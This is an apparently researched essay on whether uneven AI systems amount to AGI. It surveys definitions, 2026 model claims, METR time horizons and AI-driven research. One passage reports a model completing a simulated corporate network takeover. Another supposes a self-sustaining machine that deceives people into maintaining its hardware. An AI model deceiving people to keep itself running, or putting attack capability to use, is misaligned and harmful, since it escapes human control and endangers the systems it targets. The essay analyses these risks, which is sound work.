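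Cotra's view is a compromise. She did not require a body, since a remote worker needs only a computer, and she allowed for some gaps in ability, but she doubted that a system far below human level on many dimensions would transform the economy. The weak-link argument supports her doubt, because an economy has many steps that AI would have to speed up. If AI made half of all work infinitely fast and left the other half unchanged, then by Amdahl's law output could only double once, rather than every two and a half years, at least until people moved into the remaining work.

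Karnofsky's later writing also focuses on systems that can do all of a certain kind of work. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, describes AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system wouldn't need to be able to comfort a child, but it couldn't be seriously weak at any part of research.

### Large effects from uneven systems

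Computer security provides some of the clearest evidence that an uneven system can be powerful. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

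The weak-link argument applies here too. To complete 32 steps in a row 30% of the time, a system needs an average success rate of about 96% per step. But an attacker can tolerate failure much better than an employer can. An employer would soon dismiss an accountant who got the books right in only three years out of ten. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

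The simulation was easier than a real attack because no defenders were on duty and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, a failed first attempt might end the attack. The model failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial control systems. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

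Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release. AI seems the most likely explanation for the increase, though the timing alone can't prove it. Disclosing a flaw usually helps people fix it, so this large effect may be mostly good.

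In the institute's test, people supplied much of what the system lacked. They chose the target, told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. A criminal could do the same and would have enough common sense to make up for the model's lack of it, so gaps in a model's everyday competence are poor protection against misuse.

A machine acting entirely for itself, however, would need electricity, repairs and new chips to keep running for years without human help, and supplying these takes a lot of ordinary physical work. The weak-link argument then counts against such a machine, unless it could pay people to do the work or deceive them into doing it.

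AI research is the other field where uneven systems may already be having large effects. Anthropic estimates how much of its own research and development Claude does, using a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means level 4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

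Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the measure from its own work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in a high figure. The 26% measures who does the work, not how much the work achieves.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure the achievement. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the published version.

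If the estimate is even roughly right, it is strong evidence that a system can have large effects without replacing anyone, because METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. It also illustrates how weak links limit progress. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the company as a whole sped up by far less.

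The results at Anthropic are compatible with the papers' rejection. The company's researchers choose the problems, supervise the work and can step in when an agent goes wrong, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left their agents to work on an open question almost alone. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, AI could speed up AI research a great deal before it can produce a good paper by itself.

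### By-product or target

Developers may not have to aim at everyday competence if it comes with broader training, as some of it already has. Language models learned many of the facts that Cyc's staff had to type in, and they learned them from text that nobody wrote for that purpose. The best models also now give the correct answer, driving, when asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash to get a car cleaned.

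According to R&D World, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. He said it was "still going to be jagged", but that its lowest level of performance would be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He also said progress on one difficult engineering task was slow for a long time, then sudden between one model and the next. He has an obvious interest in making this forecast, which doesn't cover physical work.

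The research agents are evidence on the other side. They ran on a model with very broad training and could check the time and their budget at any point, but they managed both badly. Having information about a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee using that information well. We would expect this if skills depend on what training rewards, because most text doesn't record how people pace a week's work, and short tasks don't require such pacing.

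Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could perhaps target such skills by using AI reviewers to reward better research during training, since the AI reviewer recognised the faults in the papers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad or would reject everything.

AI systems probably won't acquire every part of everyday competence in the same way. Models often pick up knowledge that people write down without developers aiming for it, while skill with objects and lasting memory have needed dedicated work. Companies have a reason to pay for that work, because one weak skill can make a whole job fail. In the twenty-step job, making the strong steps perfect raises the success rate by three percentage points, while fixing the weak one raises it by 66. As models get better at everything else, their remaining everyday failures cost companies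 more, and developers are more likely to work on them directly.

| Purpose | Does the machine itself need everyday competence? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Being useful | No | People can supply what is missing and check the results cheaply |
| Replacing a person in a whole job | Usually yes | Employers can sometimes redesign the job or give the weak steps to someone else |
| Having very large or dangerous effects | Not if people direct or assist it; probably yes if it must sustain itself alone | How many weak links lie between the machine's strengths and the effect |

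## Whether AGI is the right description of present systems

In 2026 several well-known people said that AGI already exists, while others who had seen the same test results thought it was years away. Both sides agree on much of what current systems can do, so their dispute may be partly about what "AGI" means.

### The argument from breadth

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five ways in which the leading language models of the time were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online. They could do many kinds of task, from telling stories to customer service. Some could handle images, audio or video as well as text. The models could converse in dozens of languages and translate between pairs for which they had seen no example translations. They could also learn a new task from a description or a few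 examples in the user's message.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought this last ability was especially important. A narrow system does only what its engineers had in mind, even if they trained it on several tasks, whereas a user can ask a language model for something its designers never imagined. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its programs could include loops and conditional instructions.

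The comparison works better for the breadth of a system's abilities than for their level. A slow general-purpose computer gets the right answer if it has enough time and memory, but a weak language model may get the answer wrong however long it runs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Their argument therefore shows that the models could do a wide range of tasks if the standard for success is low, which is roughly what Morris and colleagues meant by "Emerging AGI".

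Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a method won't produce intelligence, and good test results can prove the critic wrong. A prescriptive critic demands that an AGI be built in a certain way, regardless of what it can do. They rejected the second kind, and said that if passing a test isn't enough, somebody should improve the test. That is good practical advice, although Block's machine with its stored conversations shows that some conditions on how a system works can be reasonable.

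### Three tiers of evidence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, make a stronger claim. They require strong performance in many fields, and think current LLMs achieve it. They don't rely on a single test. Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
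- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They don't think general intelligence requires the third, since hardly any people reach it. In their view, companies judge machines by commercial standards, such as perfect reliability, that no individual person meets.

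Much of their argument appeals to fairness. People credit strangers with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than an olympiad medal, so they should do the same for machines. But the same evidence can support different conclusions about people and machines. Someone who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also follow a film and remember last week's conversation, because nearly everybody can. A model's medal is much weaker evidence of its other abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar point about professional exams, which language models could pass without being fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

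Chen and colleagues also answer the common objection that LLMs state falsehoods confidently, replying that people do too because they have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that machines make different kinds of mistakes than people do, and another commenter added that a professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky. Neither point shows that a system that makes errors lacks general intelligence, but unpredictable errors make a system harder to rely on.

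Another objection is that LLMs need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but learning speed also affects how many skills someone can learn. Over a 40-year career, someone who needs ten years per game can master only four games, compared with 40 for someone who needs one year. A model trained on everything at once may avoid this problem for skills covered in training, but not for new ones.

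Some critics say that general intelligence requires a system to form and pursue its own goals. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which would have been intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner thought this dismissed the criticism too quickly, because he found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. AI agents already do some of this when they break a task into steps and change their approach after a failure, though people normally set the overall task.

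Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Chen and colleagues' whole argument assumes that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that humans lack it as too far removed from most discussion of AI. LeCun holds that view, so the article gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Is it only an imitation?

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, raises three objections to the article's definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. First, "cognitive" often just means "requiring intelligence", which would make the definition circular. Second, the definition fails to exclude imitations, much as defining gold as a yellow metal fails to exclude pyrite. Third, the ability to do mathematics or science is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining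 them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The comparison with pyrite is harder to answer, but a chemist can test whether something is pyrite or gold, whereas Feser doesn't think any behavioural test could distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. He relies instead on what we know about how the machines work. Stage magicians don't do real magic, however convincing the show, because they use ordinary tricks. Similarly, he argues, computers process the physical form of symbols and have no access to their meaning.

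For many abilities, imitating a result well enough means producing it. A machine that outputs a valid proof has produced a proof, whereas a magician who appears to saw someone in half hasn't done so. Feser could still be right that the machine understands nothing. Commenters on his blog asked whether his view implies that there is anything computers will never be able to do. If it doesn't, his view is compatible with the existence of AGI defined by ability.

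*Turing cycles*, a short blog post, objects to the question itself. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and film robots such as C-3PO. Human-level intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so the answer to the question in their article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post is less convincing when it says that people needed the term "AGI" only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all machine learning. Gubrud used "AGI" in 1997, and the researchers who later spread the term wanted to revive the field's original aim.

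### The claims about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Live Science, he also predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra's release, and perhaps to Astra itself. In none of these statements did he claim that Astra had passed a particular test.

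Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. According to R&D World, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI existed, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia were zero.

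Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips on which Astra was trained. His word alone is therefore weak evidence, though he could still be right.

The AGI Society, which has links to the field's conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted. OpenAI's reported scores for Astra varied widely, including 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier of mathematics problems, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had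 directly tested Astra on some other proposed parts of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, for example, the comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Several systems can each have some of the abilities needed for AGI without any one of them being an AGI.

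Astra got its most striking scores on ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (Information Age, 2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the games measure only one part of human intelligence. He thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

Demis Hassabis evidently doesn't think AGI has arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had thought it could be five to ten years away. He had earlier named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as problems researchers still had to solve.

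By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

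Even if the proof is correct, it would show superhuman ability in only one field, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it in practically every field. LeCun's examples are therefore a good reply to Musk, but a weaker one to someone who uses "AGI" only for work done at a computer.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They say four are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four would challenge the most capable people. The table is based on the assumption that they listed the tasks in that order.

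| Whom the tasks suit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging and accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert |
| The most capable people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

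If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. For these stakes to be fair, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, but may not use ten completely separate systems. The bet leaves out physical tasks, partly because advances in hardware are hard to predict.

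The list usefully commits both sides to a standard in advance, but eight out of ten is a strange pass mark for AGI. A machine that matched ordinary adults and experts at all six of the easier tasks would still fail, because it would also have to do two of the four hardest. A machine could also pass without being able to follow a film or a novel. Forrester makes the related objection that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence.

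*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as saying when Astra was released that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's record on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games makes it a plausible candidate for the video-game task, but those games are small, turn-based and much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest testing a system on 20 papers and requiring it to succeed on all of them.

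### Facts or words?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only if AGI is defined by performance on tasks. It fails if AGI requires a full human profile of abilities or efficient learning of new skills. If AGI means replacing workers, the paper finds too little evidence to decide. One person did the analysis using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so Astra's results could change the conclusion about learning. The table below roughly assesses the systems of late 2026.

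| What "AGI" means | Does any system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Competent at nearly any task that people can pose in words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, if "competent" allows for frequent mistakes |
| Strong performance in many fields, up to expert level (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably yes, for work with text, mathematics and code |
| As versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 did not; newer models lack published scores |
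| Able to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown; success at games covers only a small part |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown, and unlikely if physical work counts |

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that the two sides of such a dispute stop using the disputed word and see what they still disagree about. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have had little to argue about with Morris and colleagues in 2023, since both groups thought the models were broad and unreliable.

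Brockman and Marcus would still disagree about facts, such as how soon a system will be able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Feser and Chen would still disagree about whether a machine can understand what it writes, a question that no list of abilities will settle. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, and *Definitional alignment* argues that better evidence about abilities won't end a dispute that is partly about what people value.

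The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. A driver who is a thousand miles away doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins. Its edges blur only on arrival, when people can reasonably disagree about whether a town on the outskirts counts. On this view, arguments about the definition of AGI are a sign that it is close.

The comparison with a car journey explains why a vague word was good enough for so long. But a car is in one place at a time, while a system with a jagged profile has abilities at very different levels. Its mathematics may already meet the standard for AGI while its skill with kitchen cupboards is still far below it. People who ask whether AGI has arrived may therefore be judging different abilities.

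### Three demands on a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues think existing definitions of AGI are bad. They say a definition must be feasible, meaning the goal is possible in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to be truly general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

By their criteria, a definition of AGI is infeasible if it covers every computable task and inconsistent if it covers fewer. Since every possible definition fails one of these tests, the tests can't help us choose between definitions. The problem again comes from taking "general" to mean "universal".

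The paper's table of failed definitions lists OpenAI's definition twice, with a different fault each time. One entry attributes it to Morris and colleagues, who had only discussed it, and calls it inconsistent because it covers only economically valuable work. The other attributes it to OpenAI and calls it impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. The entries don't contradict each other because, according to a note, the table gives only one fault per definition even when there are several. But the repetition suggests that nobody checked the table carefully.

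Assessability is the most useful of the three demands. Huang's announcement in September failed it, since he didn't say what would have shown him wrong. OpenAI's definition meets it better than the table suggests, because researchers could take a representative sample of paid jobs and count those that machines do better than people, much as Nilsson proposed in 2005. They would have to update the sample as jobs changed, but economists do the same when they measure prices.

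*Definitional alignment* addresses who controls the definition, a question that Goldfeder and colleagues leave out. It recommends recording who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Such a record would make it harder for a company to set a standard and then announce that its own product has met it, though it wouldn't show which definition is best.

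### Whether to drop the term

In "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field. In their view, the term makes researchers seem to agree on an aim when they don't. It also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve, because a general system is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several different ones and involve more people in choosing them.

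Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument the same year in "AGI Is Not a Milestone". The first atomic bomb was a milestone because anyone could see that it had exploded, and its importance was clear at once. They don't expect AGI to be like that. The economic effects of a new technology depend on firms finding uses for it and reorganising their work, which usually takes decades, so reaching some level of ability wouldn't change the economy overnight.

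The reaction to Astra fits their argument, since even people who had used it couldn't agree on whether AGI had arrived. But some effects can come before firms reorganise. A model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous as soon as a criminal has access to it.

The best defence of the term "AGI" is that it names a direction of progress. People can agree that a system which learns unfamiliar games and drafts contracts is more general than Deep Blue, even if they can't agree on how general an AGI must be. Hassabis's list of missing abilities also makes sense to people who use other definitions. But this defence supports calling a system "more general" better than it supports saying that AGI has arrived, because it doesn't set a threshold for AGI.

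Changing the name doesn't remove the difficulty. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", which it describes as more skilled than the most capable people, able to work alone for weeks and available in millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it isn't entirely clear whether the term covers a fairly broad range of ability. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, suggested "artificial capable intelligence", which a system would demonstrate by quickly turning $100,000 into $1 million online. This is easier to test, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubted that being capable is the same as making money.

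### Profiles, time horizons and danger thresholds

Other approaches describe systems without a single yes-or-no label. A profile of abilities, like the ones Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues propose, shows where a system is weak. An engineer who learns that GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories knows what to work on, which the total of 57% wouldn't reveal. A profile doesn't show as well whether a system can combine its abilities to finish a job.

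Profiles based on human psychology may also miss abilities that people lack. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar combination of superhuman and subhuman abilities. If they are right, even ten scales that measure human abilities could misrepresent a system whose most important ability is on none of them.

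METR's time horizon measures how long a task a system can complete. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then tests a model on the tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, or the length of task that the model completes half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

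Time horizons show progress well because they put models from different years on one scale that most people can understand. But a model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a fifth as long. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes.

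In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because the best models had become too good for them. Testing longer horizons requires longer tasks, which cost more to write and take people days to complete.

A long horizon in software also does not mean that a model can handle ordinary jobs alone. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours, he told Roytburg (2026) for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

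Danger thresholds depend only on whether a system can do a particular kind of harm. According to Axios, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Because of this designation, OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remarks about AGI in the same week, by contrast, left users to make up their own minds.

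A threshold can miss dangers that nobody thought to list, or harm that builds up from many weak systems. It also does not show what a system is useful for. Companies write and apply many of the thresholds themselves, which again raises the question of who controls a definition.

### What depends on the word

Investors seem to care more about what AI will do than about what people call it. Roytburg reports that when markets reopened after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin thinks real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better indicator than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so they would be about ten points higher if investors expected AI to add ten points to growth.

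Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. Astra added little to the rise. Halperin also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. This is evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. It isn't evidence against AGI in the weaker senses, since a system could be broad and fairly capable without adding much to growth.

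The term "AGI" has mattered more in contracts, such as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, its early backer. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and under their original arrangement OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The terms they announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration, and the revenue sharing would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI had been verified.

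Under those terms, Brockman's personal opinion of Astra would have had no effect. The panel made it harder for either company to decide the matter in its own favour, but it would still have needed a definition precise enough to apply. The companies also gave some rights a fixed end date, so less money depended on the answer. They could renegotiate the rest at any time.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. Without an agreed test for AGI, no outsider can say when the promise takes effect.

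Lawmakers can avoid having to decide whether a model is an AGI by regulating something they can measure. The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can work it out.
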